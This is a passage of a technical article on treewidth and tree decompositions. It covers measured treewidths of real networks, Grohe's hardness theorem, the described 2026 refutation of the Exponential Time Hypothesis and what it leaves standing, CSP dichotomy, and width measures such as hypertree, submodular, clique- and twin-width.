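| Mathematicians and their advisers | 101,898 | 105,131 | 56 | 515 |
| Roads, California | 1,965,206 | 2,766,607 | 5 | 252 |
| Streets, Paris | 4,325,486 | 5,395,531 | 55 | 521 |
| Protein interactions, yeast | 2,284 | 6,646 | 54 | 255 |
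| Facebook sample | 4,039 | 88,234 | 142 | 247 |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 183,831 | 257 | 1,989 |
| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 2,427,434 | 1,007 | 19,876 |

The bounds are far apart, but some conclusions hold wherever the treewidth falls between them. Dynamic programming is feasible on the power grid, because with yes-or-no variables the table for a bag of 19 vertices has 524,288 rows. The Facebook sample has fewer vertices than the power grid, but every decomposition of it has a bag of at least 143 vertices, whose table would have about $10^{43}$ rows or more.

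Family trees are not very tree-like. Marriages between cousins create cycles in royal family trees, and mathematicians with two advisers create them in the graph linking advisers to students. The graph of mathematicians has only about 3% more edges than vertices and no clique larger than a triangle, but its treewidth is at least 56.

Roads and other infrastructure have the lowest treewidth for their size, probably because few roads cross without meeting. Maniu and colleagues fitted a curve of about $3.28 \cdot n^{0.32}$ to their upper bounds for road networks, which is close to the cube root that other researchers had conjectured. For a million junctions, the curve predicts a width of about 270, compared with 1,000 for a square grid of that size. A road network is easier to divide than a grid, but a width of 270 is still far too large for an algorithm that takes $2^w$ steps.

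Most of the other networks have a dense core surrounded by a fringe that is nearly a tree. A solver can use this by running a greedy rule until every remaining vertex has more neighbours than a set limit. On the ten-edge example with a limit of two, min-degree removes E, F and G and stops at the core A, B, C and D. The solver then handles the fringe by dynamic programming and the core by some other method. Stopping at a width between 5 and 10 usually gave the smallest core. Going further was often counterproductive, because the added edges could make the core hundreds of times larger than the original graph. The smallest core had as little as 10% of the original edges for road networks, and about half for many other networks. The densest networks, such as the citations between physics papers, hardly shrank.

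Things people write, such as database queries, tend to have much smaller treewidth than these networks. Maniu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15 million queries in which nearly all had treewidth 1, fewer than 0.003% had treewidth 2, and one had treewidth 3.

Computer programs are similar. A program's *control-flow graph* has a vertex for each instruction and an edge wherever one instruction can directly follow another. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that for programs without "goto" statements, which can jump anywhere, this graph has treewidth at most 6, however long the program is. Such programs consist of nested blocks, and control can leave a block in only a few ways, such as continuing to the next statement, breaking out of a loop or returning from the function, so a few vertices separate each block from the rest of the graph. The bound applies only to the order in which instructions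 run. The data they share can connect distant parts of the program much more densely.

### Who finds the split

The difficulty of finding a decomposition matters for a tree of agents because someone has to choose the subproblems before anyone can solve them. Seeing a small part of the graph is not enough to choose them. In a random graph with a million vertices and three edges at each, the vertices within six steps of almost any vertex form a tree of 190 vertices. The same is true deep inside a real tree with three edges at each inner vertex. An agent who sees only those 190 vertices can't tell whether the graph's treewidth is 1 or in the tens of thousands, let alone where to cut the graph.

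A restricted view of the graph is a bigger obstacle than limited memory. Korhonen and Lokshtanov mention an algorithm by Elberfeld, Jakoby and Tantau that, for fixed treewidth, needs only enough memory to keep track of a limited number of vertices at once. It rereads the graph many times and takes $n^{f(w)}$ steps. A bounded-context agent could in principle run it, given unlimited access to the whole graph and enough time. The greedy rules also involve only one vertex and its neighbours at a time, but choosing which vertex to remove next requires a comparison of all the vertices, and the added edges must be written into a shared copy of the graph, which a strict tree of agents does not have.

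Often a problem's structure is already visible, so nobody has to search for a decomposition. A compiler can derive a decomposition of a control-flow graph directly from the nested blocks into which the programmer divided the source code. A language model given a task in ordinary prose has no such structure to follow and usually has to guess where to split the task.

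## Hardness when treewidth is large, after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Dynamic programming takes time exponential in the treewidth, even when it starts from the best decomposition, but this limits only one method. A cleverer algorithm might solve problems of large treewidth without decomposing them. Nobody can rule this out without an assumption, because if P = NP, every constraint satisfaction problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whatever its constraint graph. Researchers have used several assumptions of different strengths, the most popular being the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The central theorem about treewidth doesn't depend on ETH, so it still holds after ETH's refutation.

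### Cliques and the assumption FPT ≠ W[1]

That theorem assumes *FPT ≠ W[1]*, which means that the clique problem, unlike the museum's guard problem, is not fixed-parameter tractable. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, states the assumption precisely: no algorithm decides whether a graph with $n$ vertices has a clique of size $k$ in time $F(k) \cdot n^c$, for any computable function $F$ and constant $c$. FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. W[1] contains the problems that an algorithm can translate into clique problems whose $k$ depends only on the original parameter.

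In November 2026, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir found a faster clique algorithm, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gave an algorithm for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. The hypergraph algorithm counts the copies of any fixed pattern of $k$ vertices in time $n^{(1-\varepsilon)k}$, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the edges. Both algorithms reduce the exponent of exhaustive search, which is about $k$, by a constant factor. The exponent still grows in proportion to $k$, so FPT ≠ W[1] remains open.

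### Grohe's theorem

In 2001 Martin Grohe, Thomas Schwentick and Luc Segoufin, who were studying database queries, considered all constraint problems whose constraint graph belongs to a given class, with any number of values and any constraints on pairs of neighbours. Their result covers every class of graphs that a computer can list. If the treewidths in the class have an upper bound, dynamic programming solves all these problems in polynomial time. If they have no upper bound, no polynomial-time algorithm solves them all, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

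The proof turns the search for a clique into a constraint problem on a grid. Suppose we want to find three people who are all friends with each other, and set up nine variables in a 3-by-3 grid. The value of each variable is a pair of people. If Ann, Bob and Cat are all friends, one solution is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Ann, Ann | Ann, Bob | Ann, Cat |
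| **Row 2** | Bob, Ann | Bob, Bob | Bob, Cat |
| **Row 3** | Cat, Ann | Cat, Bob | Cat, Cat |

Neighbours in a row must agree on the first person, and neighbours in a column must agree on the second. On the diagonal, the two people in a pair must be the same. Everywhere else they must be friends. If Ann is the first person throughout the first row and Bob is the second person throughout the second column, the variable where they meet holds the pair (Ann, Bob), so Ann and Bob must be friends. A $k$-by-$k$ grid does the same for $k$ people. It requires every two of them to be friends, using constraints that link only neighbouring variables.

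If a class of graphs has unbounded treewidth, then by the grid-minor theorem some graph in it has the $k$-by-$k$ grid as a minor, so each vertex of the grid comes from contracting a group of the graph's vertices. To place the grid problem on this graph, we require all variables in a group to be equal, put each grid constraint on one edge between the two corresponding groups, and allow every pair of values on the remaining edges. Searching the class for a suitable graph may take a very long time, but that time depends only on $k$. A polynomial-time algorithm for every problem on the class would therefore let us find cliques in time $F(k) \cdot n^c$, which contradicts FPT ≠ W[1].

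This argument applies only when variables can take very many values. Among a million people, for example, there are $10^{12}$ possible pairs. If the number of values is fixed, treewidth can grow slowly with problem size without making the problem hard. With three colours and treewidth $\log_2 n$, dynamic programming takes about $3^{\log_2 n} = n^{1.58}$ steps per bag, which is still polynomial.

### When the same constraint repeats

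The theorem also lets every edge have its own constraint. Suppose instead that every edge of a grid has the same symmetric constraint. If the constraint allows some pair of values $a$ and $b$, we can satisfy every edge by alternating $a$ and $b$ across the grid like the colours of a chessboard. If it allows no pair, there is no solution. Checking one edge's constraint is therefore enough to decide whether a solution exists, however large the grid's treewidth is.

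The grid folds onto a single edge in this example. A fold maps the variables of a problem onto some of those variables so that every constraint maps to a constraint of the same kind. The *core* is the smallest part that a problem can fold onto. Grohe proved in 2007 that if each constraint involves at most some fixed number of variables and FPT ≠ W[1], a class of constraint patterns guarantees polynomial time exactly when the cores have bounded treewidth. When every edge may have a different constraint, the graph cannot fold and the core is the whole graph, so the 2001 theorem is a special case.

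### Sharper bounds and their premises

Grohe's theorem leaves open how quickly the running time has to grow. For an input of size $n$ with no limit on the number of values, dynamic programming takes about $n^{w+1}$ steps. An algorithm that took $n^{\sqrt{w}}$ steps would not be polynomial either, but it would be much faster. *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (Marx, 2010) proved that such an algorithm could not exist if ETH held. Under ETH, no algorithm could take $f(G) \cdot n^{o(w/\log w)}$ steps on any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth, where $f(G)$ is any function of the constraint graph and $o(w/\log w)$ is an exponent that grows more slowly than $w/\log w$. Dynamic programming would therefore be close to optimal on every such class.

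Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag carried Marx's bound over to Bayesian networks in 2010, again under ETH.

Two years earlier, Venkat Chandrasekaran, Nathan Srebro and Prahladh Harsha had proved a weaker result under different assumptions. They showed that no class of graphs with unbounded treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. They assumed that polynomial-size circuits can't solve NP-hard problems, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and that every graph whose treewidth is at least some polynomial in $g$ has a $g$-by-$g$ grid minor. The second assumption was then a conjecture, which Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved.

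Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh studied problems with a fixed number of values, where the running time is $c^w$ times a polynomial. Three-colouring takes $3^w$, and they asked whether a better method could reduce the base to, say, 2.9. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, is the hypothesis that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Under SETH, they proved that the base cannot be lowered by any fixed amount for three-colouring, for independent set, which takes $2^w$, or for several other standard problems.

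### How ETH fell

Exhaustive search for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps. Cook notes that a branching algorithm from 1985 reduces this to about $1.618^n$. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but ETH implied that it could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

OpenAI published a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also determines whether there is one. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, for any fixed limit on clause length they take

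$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no base above 1 is a floor. Both labs checked their proofs in Lean. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that volunteers confirmed both with independent checkers and that outside researchers extended them to a standard model of a computer in early November.

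A hard formula typically has the structure of an expander, so it has no small separators and dynamic programming is useless. OpenAI's paper describes an algorithm that changes the formula until it can be split, then works out the original formula's answer. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate the algorithm with a formula that has three variables and two clauses, "X or Y" and "Y or Z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses.

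Let true be 1 and false be 0, and score each clause 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two scores for each assignment and adding up the products gives the number of satisfying assignments, just as multiplying factors did for the colourings. The score of "Y or Z" is $1-(1-Y)(1-Z)$. In this clause only, we replace $Y$ with the mixture $(1-T)Y + TZ$, where $T$ is a number we can choose.

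If Z is true, the second clause scores 1 whatever $T$ is, and three assignments of X and Y satisfy the first. If Z is false, the second clause scores $1-T$ when Y is true and 0 otherwise, and X can be either, which adds $2(1-T)$. The total is $5-2T$. At $T=0$, this is the original count. At $T=1$, the second clause becomes "Z or Z", so the two clauses share no variables. The algorithm can count the solutions of each separately and multiply, which gives $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total is linear in $T$, so its value and slope at $T=1$ determine its value at $T=0$. The slope is $-2$, so the value at $T=0$ is $3 + 2 = 5$.

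Large formulas need many such mixtures, and the total becomes a polynomial of high degree. The algorithm picks values of $T$ at which the variables fall into groups that interact only through a few sums, such as how many variables in a group are true. For every combination of those sums, it solves the groups separately. It also computes enough derivatives at each value of $T$ to reconstruct the polynomial. The hard part of the proof is keeping the work inside each group, the number of combinations, and the number of derivatives all small at once. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which contracts a tensor network.

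Treewidth still limits one version of the first method. Dias and Lima proved that when the algorithm multiplies the clause scores directly, as in the example, the computation it needs grows at least as fast as $2^{c\sqrt{w}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. The weight of $Y$ in its own clause is a polynomial in $T$ that equals 1 at $T=0$, so it can be 0 at only a few values of $T$. Most links therefore remain at some of the values the algorithm uses, and the formula keeps most of its treewidth. OpenAI's other methods avoid this limit.

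Simpler proofs followed quickly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, a self-contained, 18-page proof from November by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

None of this speeds up real computation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Even above that size, the proof doesn't immediately guarantee a gain. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima found that the guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until the formula's size has more than a billion binary digits.

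### Where the new algorithms beat treewidth

New algorithms have disproved some of the lower bounds that researchers derived from ETH. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that vertex cover and independent set now have algorithms that take $2^{o(n)}$ steps on graphs with $n$ vertices. The other bounds may still be true, even though ETH is false.

Three-colouring can also be solved in $2^{o(n)}$ time. Two true-or-false variables can encode each vertex's colour, and no clause needs more than four conditions, so the new algorithms apply directly. The 1/7-expanders have treewidth $w$ of at least about $n/22$, so on these graphs $2^{o(n)}$ is also $2^{o(w)}$. Dynamic programming over a tree decomposition takes up to $3^w$ steps, so the new algorithms are faster on large enough expanders, but only at sizes that no computer will ever reach.

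The advantage disappears when treewidth is much smaller than the number of vertices. A square grid with $n$ vertices has treewidth $\sqrt{n}$, and $3^{\sqrt{n}}$ is far smaller than the new bound.

The new algorithms also don't obviously help when the solution has to be connected. The natural way to express connectedness in short clauses is to give each vertex a pointer to its parent in a tree. Naming one of $n$ vertices takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the formula has around $n \log n$ variables. The extra factor of $\log n$ is larger than the algorithms' saving in the exponent.

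### Why cliques are still hard

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removed one reason to believe that assumption. But the new algorithms don't find cliques any faster. Suppose we want to find a clique of ten vertices in a graph with a million. Twenty bits can name any vertex, so a Boolean formula can describe the choice with 200 variables. For each pair of the ten choices, the formula needs a clause to rule out every pair of vertices with no edge between them. Each clause involves 40 variables, and there can be tens of trillions of clauses.

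The new bound holds only when clause length is fixed, but here it grows with $\log n$. Splitting a clause of 40 conditions into clauses of three requires 37 new variables. Doing this for every clause creates so many variables that even a subexponential algorithm is slower than testing every group of ten.

Molter notes that a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT being different from M[1], a class contained in W[1]. The refutation therefore shows that FPT and M[1] are the same, but nobody knows whether W[1] is larger than M[1].

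The same binary names show why FPT ≠ W[1] can replace ETH in many treewidth bounds. A separator of about $k \log_2 n$ yes-or-no variables can carry the names of $k$ vertices from one side of a problem to the other. Using constructions by Bodlaender and others, an algorithm can turn the search for a $k$-clique into a three-colouring problem of treewidth at most $g(k) \cdot \log_2 n$, for some function $g$. Suppose three-colouring could be solved in $2^{o(w)}$ time, up to a polynomial factor, where $w$ is the treewidth. For large enough $w$, the exponent would be at most $w/g(k) \le \log_2 n$, so the exponential factor would be at most $n$. The clique problem would then be fixed-parameter tractable, contradicting FPT ≠ W[1].

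We must also be able to compute how large $w$ has to be for a given saving, because otherwise the time spent on smaller cases has no computable bound. Under this condition, Molter shows that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out $2^{o(w)}$ algorithms for three-colouring, independent set and several other problems. It also rules out $2^{o(w \log w)}$ algorithms for packing cycles into a graph, the problem that Cut and Count couldn't speed up.

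This is compatible with the speedup on expanders, because the hard cases in Molter's argument have treewidth only a little above $\log n$, where the new algorithms are much slower than dynamic programming. Any algorithm whose exponent is smaller than the treewidth by more than a constant factor on *all* graphs, with a computable saving, would imply that FPT equals W[1].

### What the other bounds rest on now

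SETH implies ETH, so it is false too. But most bounds derived from it need only a weaker hypothesis, CNF-SETH, which says that no algorithm solves SAT with clauses of any length in time $(2-\varepsilon)^n$ times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Greilhuber and colleagues noted in November 2026 that nobody had refuted CNF-SETH.

An even weaker assumption is enough to prove hardness for treewidth. The *primal treewidth SETH* is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves SAT in time $(2-\varepsilon)^w$ times a polynomial, where $w$ is the width of a given tree decomposition of the formula's constraint graph. The *primal pathwidth SETH* is the same hypothesis for path decompositions. A formula with $n$ variables has pathwidth below $n$, so an algorithm that refuted the pathwidth version would also refute CNF-SETH. Since CNF-SETH is still open, so are both width versions.

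The refutation of ETH does little to weaken these hardness results, because splitting long clauses barely changes the width. A solver can break a clause of 40 conditions into a chain of short clauses and make a copy of the original clause's bag for each one. Each copy needs at most two of the 37 new variables, so the width rises by at most two, even though the formula may have far more variables. The small rise in width doesn't help an algorithm whose running time depends on the number of variables.

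The width hypotheses still support sharp results. Greilhuber and colleagues used the treewidth version to determine the best possible base of the exponential for a large family of optimization problems. This base is the size of the largest set of values for which the available constraints can express "these two variables must differ", possibly using extra variables.

*k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) had already given separate support for the treewidth version. The $k$-SUM problem asks whether some $k$ of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The standard method lists the sums of all groups of $k/2$ numbers and looks for two that cancel, which takes about $n^{k/2}$ steps. Lampis encodes this problem as a formula whose treewidth $w$ is about $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$, so $2^w$ is about $n^{k/2}$. An algorithm that solved SAT in $(2-\varepsilon)^w$ steps would therefore solve $k$-SUM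 faster than the standard method. The bounds for independent set and colouring thus hold if either CNF-SETH or the hardness of $k$-SUM holds. Hardness assumptions of this kind have not been very reliable lately, since the refutation of the Hyperclique Hypothesis also refuted a recent conjecture about finding arithmetic progressions.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, a 1990 assumption that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of $L$, so they don't refute this hypothesis. Most ETH bounds hold under it in a slightly weaker form. For example, Bonnet showed under ETH that computing treewidth takes time exponential in $n$, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$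 time.

This doesn't directly restore Marx's theorem. Since Marx allows any function $f(G)$ in the running time, the proof has to use constraint graphs that are tiny compared with the formula they encode. Even a large saving in terms of their treewidth is then less than a fixed power in terms of the formula. Both the theorem and the inference bound of Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted.

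For complete graphs, the *$k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis* can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Stefan Szeider proposed it four days after OpenAI's announcement. It concerns graphs whose vertices form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, where the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. The hypothesis is that this takes more than $2^{o(k \log k)}$ steps, so no method is much better than trying all $k^k$ ways to pick one vertex per row. If that is true, finding a $k$-clique among $n$ vertices takes more than $F(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps. The constraint graph of this problem is the complete graph on $k$ vertices, which has treewidth $k-1$, so the exponent of $n$ would have to grow in proportion to treewidth.

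Grohe's theorem also gives a weaker replacement for the bound on inference. Inference includes counting the solutions of a constraint problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. So if variables can have any number of values and FPT ≠ W[1], no class of graphs with unbounded treewidth allows polynomial-time inference.

| Bound | Original premise | Support now |
|---|---|---|
| Only bounded treewidth guarantees polynomial time (Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin) | FPT ≠ W[1] | The same |
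| Inference takes more than polynomial time in $w$ (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha) | No small circuits for NP-hard problems, and a conjecture about grid minors | No small circuits for NP-hard problems |
| No $n^{o(w/\log w)}$ algorithm for constraint problems (Marx) | ETH | No direct replacement, except on complete graphs |
| No $2^{o(w)}$ algorithm for three-colouring or independent set | ETH | FPT ≠ W[1], for computable savings |
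| No $2^{o(w \log w)}$ algorithm for cycle packing | ETH | FPT ≠ W[1], for computable savings |
| No base below 3 for three-colouring or 2 for independent set (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh) | SETH | Primal treewidth SETH, which follows from CNF-SETH or from the hardness of $k$-SUM |

### Bounds that need no assumption

Some lower bounds don't depend on any hypothesis, because they concern how compactly a tree-structured method can describe a problem's solutions. With yes-or-no variables, we can record a run of dynamic programming as a circuit. Each entry in a message becomes an OR gate, because any of several rows can make it true, and each row becomes an AND gate, because all its parts must hold. The circuit outputs "true" exactly for the problem's solutions, and its size is about $2^w$ times the number of variables.

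Such a circuit is a *structured DNNF* (decomposable negation normal form). "Decomposable" means the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable, so they describe independent parts of the problem. "Structured" means all AND gates divide the variables according to one fixed tree. Antoine Amarilli, Florent Capelli, Mikaël Monet and Pierre Senellart proved in 2020 that for a broad class of formulas, every structured DNNF has size exponential in the treewidth. The class includes all formulas without negations in which clause length and the number of clauses per variable have fixed limits.

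The museum is an example if no junction has more than three corridors. Each corridor gives one clause, which requires a guard at one end or the other. The circuit has to describe all the permitted placements of guards.

If the museum's treewidth is large, every tree that divides the junctions has some division that many corridors cross. We can pick $t$ of these corridors, with $t$ proportional to the treewidth, so that no other corridor connects their ends. We put a guard at every junction except the ends of these $t$ corridors, then put one guard on each of the $t$ corridors, at its left or right end. This gives $2^t$ permitted placements.

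At this division, a structured circuit describes the solutions as a collection of blocks, at most one per gate. Within a block, every arrangement on the left combines with every arrangement on the right to form a solution. No two of our $2^t$ placements can share a block, because they differ on some corridor, which has its guard at the left end in one placement and at the right end in the other. Combining the unguarded left end from one with the unguarded right end from the other would leave that corridor without a guard. The circuit therefore needs at least $2^t$ gates, more than a million for 20 corridors.

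Amarilli and colleagues extended the bound for these formulas to circuits that divide the variables differently in different places. The bound therefore also covers solvers that choose a new split after each decision, provided that their record of the search is a DNNF. No choice of splits lets such a solver compactly describe all the solutions of a high-treewidth formula in this class.

Finding a single solution can still be trivial, since a guard at every junction always works. The bound also doesn't apply to methods that let terms cancel, such as Cut and Count and OpenAI's algorithm, which don't have to build a description of the solutions. Cut and Count relies on disconnected sets cancelling out, and OpenAI's algorithm gets its count from a polynomial whose values at other points don't count anything.

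## Where treewidth and difficulty come apart

Grohe's theorem covers problems that allow any kind of constraint. Real problems often use only a few kinds, and with some kinds the problem is easy on every graph, even an expander.

### Constraints that are easy on any graph

In 2-SAT, every clause has at most two conditions. The clause "X or Y" means that if either one is false, the other must be true. A solver can give any variable a value and follow the consequences from clause to clause. If it finds no contradiction, it can keep all these values, because they satisfy every clause that contains one of the assigned variables. If there is a contradiction, it tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, there is no solution.

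A *Horn clause* either has the form "if A and B are true, so is C" or forbids several variables from all being true. The solver starts with every variable false and sets a variable to true only when a clause requires it. If the result violates a clause, there is no solution.

Linear equations modulo 2 fix whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Take three equations, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

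$$A+B+C=1 \qquad B+C+D=0 \qquad A+B+D=1$$

Every pair of the four variables appears together in an equation, so the constraint graph is complete and has treewidth 3. Adding the first two equations cancels B and C and leaves $A+D=1$. Adding this to the third leaves $B=0$, and the first equation then becomes $A+C=1$. So A can be 0 or 1, and either choice determines the rest. This method, *Gaussian elimination*, takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ equations in $n$ variables, whatever the constraint graph looks like.

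When the constraints are linear equations mod 2, eliminating a variable still links all its neighbours, but the message does not have to be a table. The effect of everything beyond a separator of $s$ variables on those variables can be written as at most $s$ equations. For 100 variables, that takes about 10,000 bits, compared with $10^{30}$ table entries. In 2-SAT, the message needs at most $2s^2$ clauses.

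Horn clauses can require a much longer message. Suppose that beyond the separator there are ten variables, the $i$-th of which must be true if either $X_i$ or $Y_i$ is true, and that W must be true if all ten are. Expressing this in terms of the X's, the Y's and W alone takes 1,024 Horn clauses, one for each way of picking an X or a Y from every pair. The two sides can avoid such a long message by exchanging only the separator variables found to be true, but this may take many rounds.

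Thomas Schaefer worked out in 1978 which kinds of constraint are easy when variables have two values. Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi later conjectured that for any finite set of values and any finite set of constraint types, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk each proved this independently in 2017.

Zhuk (2017) states the criterion in *A Proof of CSP Dichotomy Conjecture* as whether there is an operation that combines several permitted assignments of a constraint into another permitted one. When all but one of the operation's inputs are equal, its result must also not depend on the position of the different input.

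| Constraints | Operation that combines assignments |
|---|---|
| 2-SAT clauses | Majority vote among three |
| Horn clauses | True only if true in both of two |
| Linear equations modulo 2 | Sum of three, modulo 2 |

For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all satisfy $A+B+C=1$, and so does their sum, (1, 1, 1). They also satisfy the 3-SAT clause "A or B or C", but their majority vote is (0, 0, 0), which violates it. No operation of the required kind works for all 3-SAT clauses.

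Zhuk's algorithm starts with a local consistency check and uses the operation to shrink the variables' sets of possible values. When it can't shrink them further, it approximates the problem by a system of linear equations. It then adds equations until a solution of the system corresponds to a solution of the original problem, or until the system has no solution.

The Bulatov–Zhuk theorem restricts the constraint types and allows any graph, while Grohe's theorem restricts the graphs and allows any constraints. Neither classifies problems that are easy only because of how their graphs and constraints combine.

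### Constraints on many variables

A single constraint on 30 variables makes them a clique, so the treewidth is at least 29. But Marx (2009) notes in *Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries* that a problem with no other constraints is trivial if the constraint is given as a list of permitted combinations, because any row of the list is a solution. In a database, each stored table is a constraint of this kind, and answering a query means finding values that fit several tables at once.

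Marx gives the example of finding people who are enrolled in a course taught by their own parent. The query combines three tables:

- enrolled (person, course, date)
- teaches (parent, course, year)
- parent (parent, person)

Some bag must contain the person, the course and the parent, because each pair of them shares a table. If each table has at most $N$ rows, trying every combination of values could take $N^3$ steps. *Hypertree width* instead measures a bag by the number of tables needed to cover its variables. Two tables cover these three variables, so the bag has at most $N^2$ rows.

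*Fractional hypertree width* allows tables to have fractional weights. If each of the three tables has weight 1/2, every variable in the bag gets a total weight of 1 from the tables that contain it. The weights add up to 3/2, so by a theorem of Albert Atserias, Martin Grohe and Dániel Marx, the bag has at most $N^{3/2}$ rows. For tables with a million rows, the three bounds are $10^{18}$, $10^{12}$ and $10^9$ rows.

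Sometimes no single decomposition is good enough. Suppose a query looks for a student who takes a course from a teacher with whom they share a language. Its four tables form a cycle, student–course–teacher–language, and there are two natural ways to divide it:

- {student, course, teacher} and {teacher, language, student}
- {language, student, course} and {course, teacher, language}

The fractional hypertree width is 2. *Guanaco* (Abo Khamis and Chen, 2026) describes data on which either choice produces about $N^2$ rows. In each table, half the rows share one value in the left column, and the other half share one value in the right column.

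The remedy is to split the data. A course or language is popular if it appears in more than $\sqrt N$ rows of some table. If neither the course nor the language is popular, the solver uses the bags on the first line. Each student–course row then matches at most $\sqrt N$ teachers, and each teacher–language row matches at most $\sqrt N$ students. If either is popular, the solver uses the bags on the second line. There are at most $2\sqrt N$ popular courses, so combining them with every student–language row and every teacher–language row produces at most $2N^{3/2}$ combinations per table. The same bound holds for popular languages. The total is proportional to $N^{3/2}$.

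*Submodular width* generalises this trick. Let $N^{g(S)}$ be the number of combinations of values for a set $S$ of variables that the solver may have to consider. Then $g$ is at most 1 on the variables of each table, never decreases when $S$ grows, and is *submodular*, meaning that $g(S)+g(T) \geq g(S \cup T)+g(S \cap T)$. The submodular width is

$$\max_g \; \min_{\text{decompositions}} \; \max_{\text{bags } B} \; g(B).$$

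Fractional hypertree width has the same formula, except that the decomposition is chosen before $g$. Submodular width is never larger, because the solver can look at the data before deciding how to divide the query.

Marx proved that answering queries from a class of bounded submodular width is fixed-parameter tractable, with query size as the parameter. This still holds. The proof of the converse assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It shows that a fixed-parameter algorithm for any class of unbounded submodular width would solve 3-SAT with $m$ clauses in $2^{o(m)}$ steps, which is no longer a contradiction.

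Submodular width may not give the right running-time exponent even for a single query. In *Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths*, Bringmann and Gorbachev (2026) note that fast matrix multiplication can detect a triangle in about $N^{1.41}$ steps, although the triangle's submodular width is 1.5. They also found that for queries with at most seven variables and two columns per table, splitting values by how often they appear in the input is enough to reach the submodular width, but some larger queries need more complicated splits.

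### Dense graphs with a regular structure

A complete graph has the largest possible treewidth, but it is easy to describe and colour. *Clique-width* reflects this by counting the fewest labels needed to build a graph by creating labelled vertices, combining separate graphs, adding every edge between vertices with one label and vertices with another, and changing all of one label to another. Two labels are enough for a complete graph of any size. Each new vertex gets label 2, is connected to every vertex with label 1, and is then relabelled 1.

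Vertices with the same label get the same neighbours from then on, so a solver doesn't have to distinguish them. For three-colouring, it only has to record which colours appear under each label. There are eight possible sets of colours per label, so $k$ labels give at most $8^k$ cases, however many edges the graph has. Courcelle's theorem extends to graphs of bounded clique-width if the formula refers to sets of vertices but not sets of edges.

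Small clique-width helps here because every edge represents the same constraint. The committee with one member from each of 100 departments also has a complete constraint graph, which has clique-width 2, but small clique-width doesn't help there because each pair of departments has its own list of people who refuse to work together.

*Twin-width*, which Édouard Bonnet, Eun Jung Kim, Stéphan Thomassé and Rémi Watrigant introduced in 2020, allows for some irregularity. We merge a graph's vertices two at a time until only one remains. If only one of the two vertices is adjacent to a third vertex, the edge from the new vertex to the third becomes red, and red edges stay red in later merges. The twin-width is the smallest $d$ for which some order of merging never gives any vertex more than $d$ red edges.

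Every graph class of bounded clique-width has bounded twin-width, and so do the square grids, whose treewidth and clique-width are both unbounded. Bounded twin-width therefore covers more graphs than bounded clique-width, but it makes fewer problems tractable. Given a good order in which to merge the vertices, an algorithm can quickly check properties that involve a fixed number of vertices, such as whether there are $k$ vertices with no edges between them. Three-colouring remains NP-hard, because it is NP-hard on planar graphs, which have bounded twin-width.

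### Weak links

Treewidth depends on which parts of a problem interact, not on how strongly. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied the strength of interactions in 1961. Simon's illustration was a building whose rooms have good insulation between them, while the cubicles inside each room have thin partitions. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and every hour the four temperatures change according to this matrix:

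$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.59 & 0.39 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.39 & 0.59 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.59 & 0.39 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.39 & 0.59 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contains the weights for averaging the current temperatures to get one cubicle's next temperature. The two large blocks on the diagonal are the rooms. The difference between cubicles in the same room shrinks by 80% an hour, but the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks by only 4%.

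| Hours | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 and 20.0 | 15.0 and 5.0 |
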